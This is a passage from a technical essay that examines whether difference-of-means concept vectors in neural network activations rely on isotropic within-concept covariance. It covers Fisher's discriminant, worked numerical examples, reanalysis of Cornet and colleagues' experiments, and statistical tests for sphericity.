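and the same reasoning applies to the other two. So if a method treats every difference between members of three or more concepts as optimal, it does assume that each concept is isotropic, and the equivalence that Cornet and colleagues state is correct in this sense.

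Under the common-shape hypothesis, Q is a multiple of the same matrix C for every pair, so multiplying by C⁻¹ turns any difference of means into Fisher's direction. If concepts have different shapes, each pair generally needs its own correction.

### Why k-means favours round clusters

K-means also assumes isotropy, independently of the argument about Fisher's direction. Its objective is to minimise the total squared Euclidean distance from each vector to its centroid. Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, so k-means can't account for a cluster that is naturally long and thin.

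K-means can group differences wrongly when they vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose two equally common kinds of difference form normally distributed clouds in two dimensions, each with variance 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. One cloud is centred 3 units above the origin and the other 3 units below, so the centres are six standard deviations apart vertically and a horizontal line separates the clouds almost perfectly. Splitting the points along that line leaves an average squared distance of 100 + 1 = 101 from the centroids. Splitting them along the vertical axis instead leaves about 36 horizontally and 10 vertically, a total of 46. K-means with two clusters minimises this distance, so it favours the second split, which mixes the two kinds. Its centroids lie about 8 units to the left and right of the origin, and neither direction distinguishes the two kinds.

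If we subtract random members of concept B from random members of concept A, the differences have mean μ_A − μ_B and covariance Σ_A + Σ_B, which are the δ and Q of Fisher's formula. K-means works best on these differences when Q is round, which is also when δ is certain to be the best direction by Fisher's criterion. When Q is elongated, k-means may group the wrong differences together. Even if a group is perfect, its centroid is the plain difference of means (apart from the effect of the weights), with no correction for Q.

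With thousands of clusters, k-means could divide each flat cloud in the example into many short pieces. Most of the upper cloud's pieces would have centroids far to the left or right, but a centroid near the middle might point almost straight up, the direction that separates the two kinds. A large set of centroids can therefore include a good concept vector by luck, even if the clusters are far from round. This matters for the experiments because they score each method by the best of its concepts.

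### What the experiments found

Cornet and colleagues tested the method on the last transformer block of six networks: CLIP and DINOv2 for images; DeBERTa, BART's encoder and the small language model Pythia-70M for text; and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer for sound. The five datasets have labels for 874 attributes, including kinds of object, the artist, style and genre of paintings, the sentiment of film reviews, parts of speech, and named entities (mentions of people, places and organisations).

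Their main measure is probe loss. For each attribute, they trained a separate logistic classifier on each extracted concept, using only an input's projection onto that concept. They then recorded the lowest cross-entropy among these classifiers, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes. For labels with several classes, they reported the median over the classes. If ImageNet's 100 classes are equally common, a classifier that ignored the activations and gave each class a probability of 1% would have a loss of 0.056.

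The method had the lowest probe loss of any unsupervised method on 13 of the 20 combinations of network and labels, including six of the eight image tasks and six of the eleven text tasks. Its rivals were independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. The published table gives one of the autoencoders the same three scores on Pythia as independent component analysis, which looks like a copying error, so that comparison may be unreliable.

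The table below shows some of the results, along with those of linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels. Lower is better.

| Network and labels | Discriminant analysis, with labels | Cornet and colleagues | Best other unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, objects | 0.0083 | 0.0128 | 0.0154 |
| CLIP, artist | 0.0084 | 0.0119 | 0.0125 |
| CLIP, style | 0.0465 | 0.0560 | 0.0558 |
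| CLIP, genre | 0.0976 | 0.1230 | 0.1360 |
| DeBERTa, named entities | 0.0429 | 0.0665 | 0.0775 |
| Pythia, named entities | 0.0742 | 0.1121 | 0.1321 |
| BART, named entities | 0.6326 | 0.2148 | 0.2719 |
| Audio transformer, sounds | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | 0.0169 |

Some of the method's advantages are small but consistent. On CLIP's activations for paintings, it had a lower loss than the best-performing type of autoencoder on 140 of 167 attributes. But it does poorly on some text. For the sentiment of reviews in DeBERTa, its loss was 0.6849, barely below the 0.693 expected from chance if positive and negative reviews are equally common.

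The concepts were also fairly stable across random seeds. When Cornet and colleagues repeated the extraction on CLIP and ImageNet with different seeds, a concept's correlation with its closest counterpart in another run averaged 0.82. The simplest autoencoder averaged 0.84 but had worse probe losses. Concept vectors could also steer the networks. Adding a "baseball" vector in DeBERTa changed a sentence about basketball and the NBA into one about baseball and the MLB. Subtracting the same vector restores the original activation exactly, whether or not the activations are isotropic.

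Good probe losses don't show that concepts are isotropic either. Each unsupervised method except independent component analysis has 6,144 candidate vectors for each attribute, and the evaluation uses the labels to choose the best one. A method can therefore do well if one of its vectors happens to avoid the directions with high variance. Comparing the difference-based method with autoencoders doesn't test the assumption, because they differ in many ways besides how they treat covariance.

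Cornet and colleagues' ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time, suggests that the advantage comes largely from weighting by skewness, a step that the argument from Fisher's criterion gives no reason to take. Without the weights, clustering the differences gave losses of 0.0128 for artists in CLIP and 0.0841 for named entities in DeBERTa, no better than the 0.0125 and 0.0839 of an ordinary autoencoder trained on activations. Adding the weights lowered the losses to 0.0119 and 0.0665. Using differences also matters, since weighted clustering of the activations themselves gave 0.0133 and 0.1184.

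Real skewness rules out spherical symmetry for the whole cloud of activations, but individual concepts could still be round. For example, two round normal clusters could each have a standard deviation of 1, with means 10 units apart, and contain 10% and 90% of the inputs. The skewness of the mixture along the line between the means would be about 2.3, although neither cluster is skewed. Skewness doesn't rule out an isotropic covariance for the whole cloud either, because a skewed distribution can have the same variance in every direction.

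The comparison with discriminant analysis is closer to a test, because discriminant analysis corrects for covariance. It had a lower loss than Cornet and colleagues' method on 15 of the 20 tasks, including all four on CLIP, tied on one and lost on four. If within-concept covariances were exactly round, the correction would bring no benefit. However, discriminant analysis also uses class labels, which alone could explain its lower losses. Cornet and colleagues don't include a supervised difference of means, which would separate the two explanations because it uses the labels but doesn't correct for covariance.

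The BART results, where discriminant analysis lost by the widest margins, are not evidence for isotropy either. Cornet and colleagues explain them by saying that BART's concepts violate two assumptions of discriminant analysis, normality and equal covariances. That may be so, but concepts that violate both can be either round or elongated. With nine entity labels, a classifier that ignored the activations and predicted each label at its overall frequency would have a median loss of at most 0.50. (A higher median would require at least five labels that each cover more than 20% of the data.) The median loss for discriminant analysis was 0.6326. If the losses are plain averages over the data, it did worse than a classifier that ignored the activations, which suggests a problem with the fit or the classifiers rather than the shape of the concepts.

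### The version that allows anisotropy

Cornet and colleagues did try dropping the assumption. In an appendix, they extend the method by analogy with quadratic discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own covariance matrix. Each pair of activations now produces a curved scoring function instead of a direction:

score(x) = −½ xᵀAx + b · x,

where A = Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σⱼ⁻¹ and b = Σᵢ⁻¹xᵢ − Σⱼ⁻¹xⱼ. They estimate Σᵢ and Σⱼ from the 50 nearest neighbours of each activation and then cluster the functions much as before.

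They ran this version on CLIP's activations for paintings, where its loss was 0.0124 for artists and 0.1305 for genres, compared with 0.0119 and 0.1230 for the original method. Because it brought no improvement, they kept the isotropic method for the rest of the paper. They suggest this may be because covariances are hard to estimate in so many dimensions, and they don't present the result as evidence that concepts are isotropic.

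It would be weak evidence, since the extension still relies on isotropy in several places. Fifty points can vary around their mean in at most 49 directions, so in a 768-dimensional space the raw covariance estimate has zero variance in at least 719. Cornet and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. In those 719 or more directions, the variance comes entirely from the identity and is the same in all of them. The choice of neighbours may bring the estimate even closer to isotropic. When points are dense, the 50 nearest to any point fill a small ball, even if the whole cloud is long and thin, though this effect is weaker when points are as sparse as they are in 768 dimensions.

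The formula for comparing two scoring functions assumes isotropy again, this time for the whole cloud. Cornet and colleagues define the distance between two functions as their average squared disagreement over inputs from a round normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. After dropping a term that they expect to be small, they obtain

distance² = ½‖A₁ − A₂‖² + ‖b₁ − b₂‖²,

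where ‖A₁ − A₂‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. They write that using a different variance, α, would only rescale the distance. That is true of the linear term alone. With variance α, the first term is multiplied by α² and the second by α, so the choice of α determines how much the curvature of the functions counts compared with their direction. A value of 1 has no special status for CLIP's activations, and another choice could produce different clusters.

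The extension also changes more than one assumption at once. If one cluster has covariance I and the other 2I, both are isotropic and the original derivation applies, so the best direction by Fisher's criterion is xᵢ − xⱼ. The quadratic version instead uses A = ½I and b = xᵢ − ½xⱼ. Allowing clusters to differ in spread therefore changes the method even when every cluster is isotropic. A more direct test would keep the scores linear and replace each difference with (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹(xᵢ − xⱼ).

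The comparison that favored the original method may not have been fair, because the appendix describes the weights used to recompute centroids as "usually uniform" and doesn't specify which weights produced the reported scores. If the weights were uniform, the quadratic version's score of 0.0124 for artists should be compared with the linear method's 0.0128 without skewness weights, and allowing anisotropy would have helped slightly.

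The extension's score for painting styles is almost certainly a misprint. The December 2025 version of the paper gives a loss of 0.6160, eleven times that of the original method, but a classifier that used only the overall frequencies of the 27 styles would have a median loss of at most 0.26. The text also says that the extension outperformed the autoencoders on these paintings, and the best autoencoders scored 0.0558 on styles. The intended figure may be 0.0616, but that would still be worse than 0.0558, so the extension would have outperformed the autoencoders on artists and genres but not on styles.

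## What an uneven covariance does to a concept direction

The loss from using the difference of means instead of Fisher's direction depends on the covariance within each concept and on the difference's orientation relative to that covariance. For some purposes there is no loss.

### A worked example

If the means of the two level cigars are only 2 units apart on each axis, even a good detector makes mistakes. The difference of means is then δ = (2, 2). Each cigar again has variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so both concepts have the covariance matrix Σ = diag(9, 1), and Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹δ, is again proportional to (1, 9). The angle between δ and Fisher's direction is about 39 degrees.

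A simple detector projects each activation onto a direction w and guesses the concept from the side of the midpoint on which it falls. Its separation d is the distance between the projected means in standard deviations:

d = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw).

If the concepts are equally common and their clouds are normally distributed, the detector's accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) gives this formula for any linear rule.

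The separation is 4/√10, or 1.26, along the difference of means and 20/√90, or 2.11, along Fisher's direction, so accuracy rises from 74% to 85%. Fisher's rule has the lowest error any detector can achieve on these clouds. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives that error as Φ(−½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

Using only the vertical coordinate gives the right answer 84% of the time, and using only the horizontal one gives it 63% of the time. The plain difference, which uses both, is therefore less accurate than the vertical coordinate alone.

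### How much separation the difference of means can lose

An inequality due to the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich limits the damage. It uses the condition number κ, which is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the smallest. For any vector x other than zero,

(xᵀx)² / [(xᵀΣx)(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)] ≥ 4κ / (1 + κ)².

If x = δ, the left side is the squared separation along the difference of means divided by the best squared separation. If x = Σ^(−½)δ, the difference after whitening, the left side is the squared cosine of the angle between the difference of means and Fisher's direction. So the squared separation along the difference of means is at least 4κ/(1 + κ)² times the best, and the cosine is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ).

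For the cigars, κ is 9 and the difference of means keeps 36% of the best squared separation, which is the minimum possible for that κ. At κ = 100, the minimum is 3.9%, and the cosine between the difference of means and Fisher's direction can be as low as 0.198, an angle of about 79 degrees. The accuracy of detecting a concept could then fall from 99% along Fisher's direction to 68% along the difference of means.

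The difference does this badly only when it lies in a particular position relative to the cloud. It loses the most separation when it has equal components along the cloud's longest and shortest axes and none along any other, as (2, 2) does. Its angle with Fisher's direction is greatest when those two components are the same number of standard deviations long. For the cigars, that difference is (3, 1), which is 53 degrees from Fisher's direction but keeps 61% of the best squared separation. Its angle is larger than that of (2, 2) but it loses less separation, so the angle between two directions is a poor guide to how much their detection performance differs.

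In hundreds of dimensions, a difference will rarely lie along just two axes. Fan and colleagues work out the case where it has equal components along all of them. The best squared separation is then larger than the plain difference's by a factor equal to the average eigenvalue times the average of the inverse eigenvalues. In their numerical example, half of the eigenvalues are ten times the other half, and the factor is about 3. They report error rates of 30.9% for the plain difference and 6.7% for Fisher's direction. The second figure should be 19.3%, because they multiply the separation by 3 when the factor applies to its square. An error rate of 6.7% would require the larger eigenvalues to be about 34 times the smaller ones.

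The condition number is of little use in such cases because it depends on only two eigenvalues. The table compares three clouds in 768 dimensions, all with a condition number of 100. The last two columns give the squared separation along the difference of means, as a share of the largest possible along any direction. In the "even" column, the difference has equal components along all the axes. In the "proportional" column, each component is proportional to the cloud's standard deviation along that axis.

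| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Kept, even | Kept, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, 767 of 1 | 70 | 89% | 9% |
| Falling from 100 to 1 by a constant factor | 327 | 22% | 43% |
| 384 of 100, 384 of 1 | 392 | 4% | 51% |

The order of the clouds reverses between the columns. A single long axis does little harm if the difference between the means has only an ordinary component along it, but a lot if the means also differ most along that axis. In the proportional case, the share kept is the participation ratio divided by the number of dimensions. In the even case, the share kept is smaller for clouds with higher participation ratios. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't determine how much a method loses by assuming isotropy.

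The same problem affects a signal-to-noise measure in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), defined as the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two groups. For the cigars, this measure is 8/20, or 0.4. Turning the difference until it is horizontal or vertical, without changing its length, leaves the measure at 0.4, but the best possible accuracy is 68% for the horizontal difference and 92% for the vertical one. If the clouds were round, turning the difference would not affect accuracy.

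### Detecting a concept and describing it

So far, a good direction has meant one that detects a concept. A direction can also describe how activations change when the concept is present, and the difference of means does this without correction. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish these two uses for brain recordings. They use "filter" for a vector that extracts a signal from the data and "pattern" for one that gives the signal's effect on each measurement.

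In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). But only the first sensor records the signal, so the signal's pattern is (1, 0). Treating the filter's weights as a map of the signal would wrongly place it at both sensors.

Another of their examples has two normal clouds whose means differ only in the first coordinate, by 3. The coordinates are negatively correlated within each cloud, with covariance rows of (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Fisher's direction is (1, 2), so the second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, even though it carries no information about the class on its own. Adding it helps because the negative correlation cancels part of the noise in the first coordinate. Accuracy is 93% with the first coordinate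 alone and 99% with Fisher's direction.

The reason the difference of means estimates the pattern is short. Suppose that an activation is

x = m + ya + ε,

where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, a is the pattern, and ε is everything else that varies, including other concepts. If ε has the same average with and without the concept, subtracting the two group means leaves exactly a. The covariance of ε doesn't appear in the calculation, so the result is the same whether the clouds are round or elongated. For the cigars, (1, 1) is the right direction for describing the concept and (1, 9) is the right one for detecting it.

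Haufe and colleagues also show that a single filter w can be converted into a pattern proportional to Tw, where T is the covariance of the whole cloud. For two equally common cigars, T has rows (10, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by the filter (1, 9) gives (19, 19), which points in the same direction as the difference of means.

The same conversion shows a risk in using the difference of means as a detector. Multiplying T by (1, 1) gives (11, 3), so inputs that score highly along the plain difference differ from the average mostly in the horizontal direction, where the noise is. A researcher who interpreted the direction from its highest-scoring inputs would partly be looking at variation unrelated to the concept. The highest-scoring inputs along Fisher's direction differ from the average along (1, 1), which is the direction of the difference of means.

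Cornet and colleagues use their concept vectors both to detect labelled attributes and to change sentences. Isotropy matters for detection. But when they add a "baseball" vector to change a sentence, they use it to describe a change, which is valid even if the cloud of activations is elongated.

The assumption about averages still matters, because an attribute that is more common in one group contributes to the difference of means whatever the covariance is. Filters have the same problem, and Haufe and colleagues conclude that neither kind of vector can separate sources that vary together.

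### Filters and patterns in image networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied the distinction to concept activation vectors in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). These vectors are usually the weights of a linear classifier that separates the activations of examples with a concept from those of examples without it, so they are filters. Pahde and colleagues replaced them with patterns, which for a yes-or-no concept are differences between the two groups' mean activations.

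Researchers inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They compared the activations of the same image with and without the concept and treated the change as the true direction. At every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The classifier's weights separated the examples better. The test partly favors the difference of means, which is designed to estimate this kind of change. But the classifier's better separation confirms that real activations are uneven enough for the direction that best separates the examples to differ from the direction in which the concept changes them.

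The choice between a filter and the difference of means also affected what happened when they retrained networks to stop relying on an artefact. In the X-ray data, they had brightened a fifth of the images from one age group, and EfficientNet-B0 had learned to use brightness as a shortcut. Penalising its sensitivity to the difference of means raised its accuracy on brightened images from 46% to 61%, while four kinds of filter got no higher than 50%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 79% to 74%. With ResNet-18, the best filter reached 74% on brightened images and the difference of means 67%, so a more accurate description of a concept doesn't always produce a better correction.

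In contrast, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that different methods gave very similar vectors. That might suggest that covariance matters little in practice, but there is another explanation. Most classifiers include a penalty on large weights, which pulls a filter towards the difference of means. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) describes the two as opposite ends of one family of rules. Discriminant analysis with a penalty λ uses the direction

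(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

which is Fisher's direction when λ is 0 and approaches the plain difference as λ grows. For the cigars, λ = 7 gives (1, 2), with an accuracy of 80%.

Wenkmann and Garreau's equations lead to the same formula. They study logistic regression with n fixed examples of a concept and unlimited random inputs. If the random inputs have normally distributed activations with covariance Σ, the classifier's weights converge to a multiple of (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹δ. Here Σ is the covariance of the whole cloud, because the random inputs come from the entire training set. When λ/n is large compared with the eigenvalues of Σ, the classifier returns the difference of means δ even if the cloud is far from round, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence of isotropy.

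### Cosines between concepts

Researchers often compare concept directions by cosine similarity and treat a high cosine as a sign that two concepts are related. When the covariance is uneven, the cosine between two concepts depends on which kind of direction they compare.

Suppose that two concept differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1) in the space of the cigars, where the standard deviation is 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. The cosine between them is 0.8, because they share a large horizontal component and differ only in a small vertical one. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Fisher's directions for the same concepts are proportional to (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine is −0.8. The same two concepts can therefore look closely related, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending on which directions are compared.

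Pahde and colleagues show why patterns and filters err in opposite ways. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by 1,000 also multiplies that coordinate of the pattern by 1,000, but divides that coordinate of a filter from unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. Cosines between patterns therefore tend to depend mostly on high-variance directions, and cosines between filters on low-variance ones. For patterns, this holds only if concept means differ more in the directions where examples vary more. That is plausible when the variation within a broad concept comes partly from narrower concepts with different means, such as breeds of dog, but it doesn't follow from the covariance alone.

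An uneven covariance also increases the typical size of the cosine to expect by chance, which is roughly one divided by the square root of the participation ratio. For two random vectors from a round distribution in 768 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.04, positive or negative. If concept differences were spread like the first cloud in the table, with a participation ratio of 70, the typical size for unrelated concepts would be about 0.12. A cosine of 0.15, which would be remarkable under the round distribution, would then be ordinary.

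### Where estimation error collects

An analyst has to estimate the means from a limited number of examples. If the concept's examples are fixed and the comparison group consists of N random inputs with covariance Σ, the error in the difference of means has covariance Σ/N. Wenkmann and Garreau state the total error, summed over all coordinates, as

tr(Σ)/N,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the eigenvalues. Doubling the number of random inputs halves the total. The total doesn't depend on how the variance is divided among the directions, so a round cloud and a long thin one with the same total variance give equally large errors. But the error has the shape of the cloud. A direction with 100 times the variance has 100 times the squared error.

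If the analyst also samples the concept's examples, both means contribute error to the estimated difference. With 25 examples from each cigar, its standard error is 0.85 horizontally and 0.28 vertically, compared with a true gap of 2 on each axis. The estimate is therefore less reliable on the horizontal axis, which is also the worse axis for detection, and the plain difference still gives that axis full weight.

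These errors can make unrelated concepts look alike. Analysts often use the same set of random inputs as the baseline for several concepts. Any error in the mean of those inputs enters every concept direction, and on average it adds tr(Σ)/N to the dot product of each pair. Most of this shared error lies along the directions of greatest variance, so the concept directions all tilt the same way.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rule on image networks, a model of tabular data, text models including BERT, and the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA. They varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each size. The total variance fell roughly as 1/N in every case, for both classifiers and differences of means. On the tabular data, where they compared how much computing each method needed, the difference of means was the most stable for a given amount. These experiments measured the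 sum of the errors over all coordinates, so they don't show how evenly the errors were spread in CLIP or the text models.

The direction of the error matters for TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which uses these vectors to measure how much a concept influences a network's decisions. For each input, TCAV takes the dot product of the concept vector with the gradient g, the direction in activation space that raises the class score fastest. The TCAV score is the share of inputs with a positive dot product. For the difference of means, the variance of each dot product is gᵀΣg/N, so a gradient along the horizontal axis of the cigars gives nine times the variance of an equally long vertical gradient. In most of their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score barely fell as N grew. They attribute this largely to inputs whose dot products are close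 to zero, where a tiny error can change the sign, and recommend averaging the score over several runs.

Correcting for covariance moves the estimation error into the directions with the least variance, because the error in Σ⁻¹δ has covariance Σ⁻¹/N even when the analyst knows Σ exactly. In practice, the analyst must also estimate Σ, and inverting the estimate magnifies mistakes in its smallest eigenvalues. Bickel and Levina's *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* proves that a rule that ignores correlations can greatly outperform Fisher's estimated rule when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations. Fisher's direction achieves 85% accuracy in the worked example with a known covariance, but it might fall well short of that when estimated from a few dozen examples in 768 dimensions.

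### The spike-triggered average

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to find which stimulus features a neuron responds to. They present randomly varying stimuli, such as flickering images, and average those that came just before the neuron fired. If all the stimuli average to zero, this spike-triggered average is the difference of means between the stimuli that preceded a spike and all the stimuli.

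Suppose a neuron weights two features of a stimulus by (1, 9), and the features are normally distributed with variances 9 and 1. The spike-triggered average is then proportional to the covariance multiplied by the weights, which is (9, 9). It points along (1, 1), as the difference of means did for the cigars, but this time the neuroscientist wants the weights, so (1, 1) is wrong. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the covariance recovers the direction (1, 9).

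The uncorrected average is an unbiased estimate of the weights' direction only if the stimuli are spherically symmetric. An isotropic covariance is not enough. For example, stimuli spread evenly over a square with corners at (±1, ±1) have an isotropic covariance, but a neuron with weights (1, 2) and a very high threshold would fire only for stimuli close to the corner at (1, 1). The average would then point toward that corner instead of along the weights. Correcting for covariance works in general only if some linear change of coordinates makes the stimuli spherically symmetric.

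This method uses the covariance of all the stimuli, which corresponds to the covariance of all the activations. The parallel is closest when a concept's label is computed from the activations, for example when the "concept" is that a later neuron fires or that the model gives a certain answer. The difference of means then depends on both the weights the network uses to compute the label and the covariance of all the activations. When the label comes from outside the network, as when a person labels a photograph as showing a dog, there may be no such weights to recover, and the difference of means describes how the activations of dog pictures differ from those of other pictures.

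## How to test the hypothesis

Testing the isotropy hypothesis requires estimating a within-concept covariance and summarising how uneven its eigenvalues are. With only a few hundred examples, the estimated eigenvalues are uneven even for a perfectly isotropic concept, and the usual correction makes anisotropic concepts look isotropic. The common summaries of the eigenvalues are also poor predictors of how well a difference of means detects a concept.

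### Four measures of unevenness

The condition number, the participation ratio (PR), IsoScore and effective rank each summarise the eigenvalues in a single number. In d dimensions, Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore equals (PR − 1)/(d − 1), so it runs from 0 to 1. Effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance that belongs to the i-th eigenvalue. For an isotropic cloud, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal d, and the condition number and IsoScore both equal 1.

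The table shows these measures for three clouds in 768 dimensions. The last column is the fraction of the best possible squared separation that the difference of means achieves when it has equal components along all the axes.

| Eigenvalues | Condition number | Participation ratio | Effective rank | IsoScore | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, 767 of 1 | 100 | 70 | 510 | 0.09 | 89% |
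| 767 of 1, one of 0.01 | 100 | 767 | 767 | 1.00 | 89% |
| 384 of 100, 384 of 1 | 100 | 392 | 406 | 0.51 | 4% |

The condition number is the same for all three clouds, although the difference of means does far worse on the last. The participation ratio and IsoScore are lowest for the cloud with one long axis. They barely fall for a cloud with one short axis, even though the short axis reduces separation just as much. Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to rise in proportion to the number of dimensions that a cloud uses evenly, so a cloud that is completely flat in one of 768 dimensions still scores 0.999, even though that dimension would perfectly separate two concepts that differed along it at all.

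Keeping only as many dimensions as the participation ratio indicates typically leaves out some of the variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that if the participation ratio is 70, the 70 largest eigenvalues typically account for only 70–80% of the variance.

### Why small samples mislead

An analyst sees only the sample covariance, whose eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this effect when the numbers of dimensions and examples are both large. Li and Yao (2017), in *On structure testing for component covariance matrices of a high-dimensional mixture*, give its limits. If a cloud has variance σ² in every direction, its sample eigenvalues range from

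σ²(1 − √c)² to σ²(1 + √c)²,

where c is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

Most classes in ImageNet's full training set have 1,300 images. In 768 dimensions, c is then 0.59, and the sample eigenvalues of an isotropic class would range from 0.054 to 3.13 times the true variance. The condition number would be about 58 instead of 1. Cornet and colleagues' ImageNet data have only about 500 images per class. With 500 images, the sample covariance has zero variance in at least 269 directions, so it is singular and its condition number is infinite. An isotropic class would need about 26,000 images for its expected condition number to fall below 2.

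The participation ratio is less fragile, but small samples lower it too. Its denominator is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which in a sample equals the average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs of centred activations, including each activation paired with itself. If the activations have d dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction, (xᵢ · xⱼ)² averages about d for two different activations, but about d² for an activation paired with itself. With n examples, only one pair in n is a self-pair, but these pairs add about d²/n to a sum that should be d. For 1,300 images in 768 dimensions, they add about 454 to 768, and the participation ratio falls from 768 to about 483.

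Chun and colleagues derive a general approximation for data in which both the inputs and the neurons are samples from larger populations. An analyst of a neural network can record every coordinate, so only the sampling of inputs matters, and the approximation becomes

1/PR_observed ≈ 1/n + 1/PR_true.

The table shows what this implies for a round concept and for an elongated one with a true participation ratio of 100.

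| Examples | Condition number, round | Participation ratio, round | Participation ratio, elongated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | infinite | 47 | 33 |
| 500 | infinite | 303 | 83 |
| 1,300 | 58 | 483 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 713 | 99 |

With 50 examples, the two concepts look similar, although one spreads evenly over nearly eight times as many directions as the other. A participation ratio of 300 could mean severe anisotropy in a sample of 10,000, but an isotropic concept would give the same ratio in a sample of 500.

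The simplest correction is to leave out the pairs that match an activation with itself. Chun and colleagues do this by averaging only over distinct inputs, with extra terms for the unknown mean, and their estimates for brain recordings and language-model activations stayed stable as the sample size changed. Another option is to split a concept's examples at random into halves A and B, compute a covariance matrix from each, and use

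PR = tr(S_A) tr(S_B) / tr(S_A S_B),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they cancel in the product S_A S_B.

Split halves also help to judge individual axes, because only an axis that is really long would be long in both halves. If a class were round, the longest axis in one half of 650 images would still appear to have 4.4 times the average variance. The other 650 images would have the average variance along that axis, give or take 6%.

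*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimates a related quantity, the participation ratio of tokens' average states, which measures how evenly those averages vary across directions. Each average is taken over a limited number of contexts, and the resulting errors are roughly isotropic, which raises the ratio. The sample eigenvalues are also more spread out than the true ones, which lowers it. The variance that causes the first error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. The paper therefore computes the ratio from two disjoint halves of the contexts, which removes both errors.

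### Shrinkage errs in the other direction

Shrinkage towards a multiple of the identity, the usual remedy for a singular covariance matrix, can make a detector more accurate. But it is a poor way to test whether a cloud of activations is isotropic, because it pulls the eigenvalues together. For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, giving half the weight to the identity scaled by their mean, 5, changes them to 7 and 3, and the condition number drops from 9 to 2.3.

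When examples are scarce, shrinkage puts most of the weight on the identity. Suppose an analyst has 50 examples of a concept whose true participation ratio is 100 in 768 dimensions. The uncorrected estimate would be about 33. Shrinkage with the weight that minimises the average squared error in the covariance matrix, about 70% on the identity, would raise the estimate to roughly 260. Cornet and colleagues' extension for anisotropic concepts similarly applies shrinkage to 50 neighbours of each activation.

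### John's test

Correcting the bias still leaves chance variation, so the analyst needs to know how large a departure from isotropy could arise by luck. The statistician S. John proposed a statistic for this purpose in 1971:

U = (1/d) tr[(S/(tr S/d) − I)²],

where S is the sample covariance matrix. Dividing S by tr S/d, its average eigenvalue, makes the eigenvalues average 1. U is then their average squared distance from 1. For a cloud with variances 9 and 1, the rescaled eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and U is 0.64.

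Wang and Yao note in *On the sphericity test with large-dimensional observations* (2013) that U is the variance of the eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean. This means U = d/PR − 1, so U contains the same information as the participation ratio and IsoScore. The advantage of U is that statisticians have worked out how it varies when the true covariance is isotropic.

Ledoit and Wolf (2002), in *Some Hypothesis Tests for the Covariance Matrix*, did this for normally distributed data when the numbers of dimensions and examples grow in proportion. They proved that the sample value of U approaches the true value plus d/n. If the cloud is round, nU − d is approximately normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, even when there are more dimensions than examples. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013) gives the resulting rule, which at the 5% level is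 to reject isotropy if

½(nU − d − 1) > 1.645.

In Ledoit and Wolf's simulations, the test detected fairly mild anisotropy. When half of the 256 eigenvalues were twice as large as the other half, it rejected isotropy 24% of the time with 17 examples and 96% with 65. *Testing the Sphericity of a covariance matrix* (2015) found that John's test also performed well with 64 examples in as many as 3,200 dimensions.

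The classical alternative, the likelihood-ratio test, compares the geometric mean of the eigenvalues with their ordinary mean. It doesn't work when there are more dimensions than examples, because some sample eigenvalues are then zero, and it can fail when there are nearly as many dimensions as examples. With 64 examples in 60 dimensions, Wang and Yao found that a standard version rejected isotropy for 76% of perfectly isotropic samples, while a version of John's test rejected it for 5%, as intended. But the likelihood-ratio approach has an advantage over John's test in detecting eigenvalues near zero. In tests of whether a covariance matrix is exactly the identity, *Identity Tests for High Dimensional Data Using RMT* (2012) found that a corrected likelihood-ratio test detected these better than Ledoit and Wolf's test, which was better at detecting large eigenvalues. Eigenvalues near zero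 correspond to very short axes, which matter for concept directions, so a small U doesn't rule out a large gain from correcting for covariance.

### When activations are not normal

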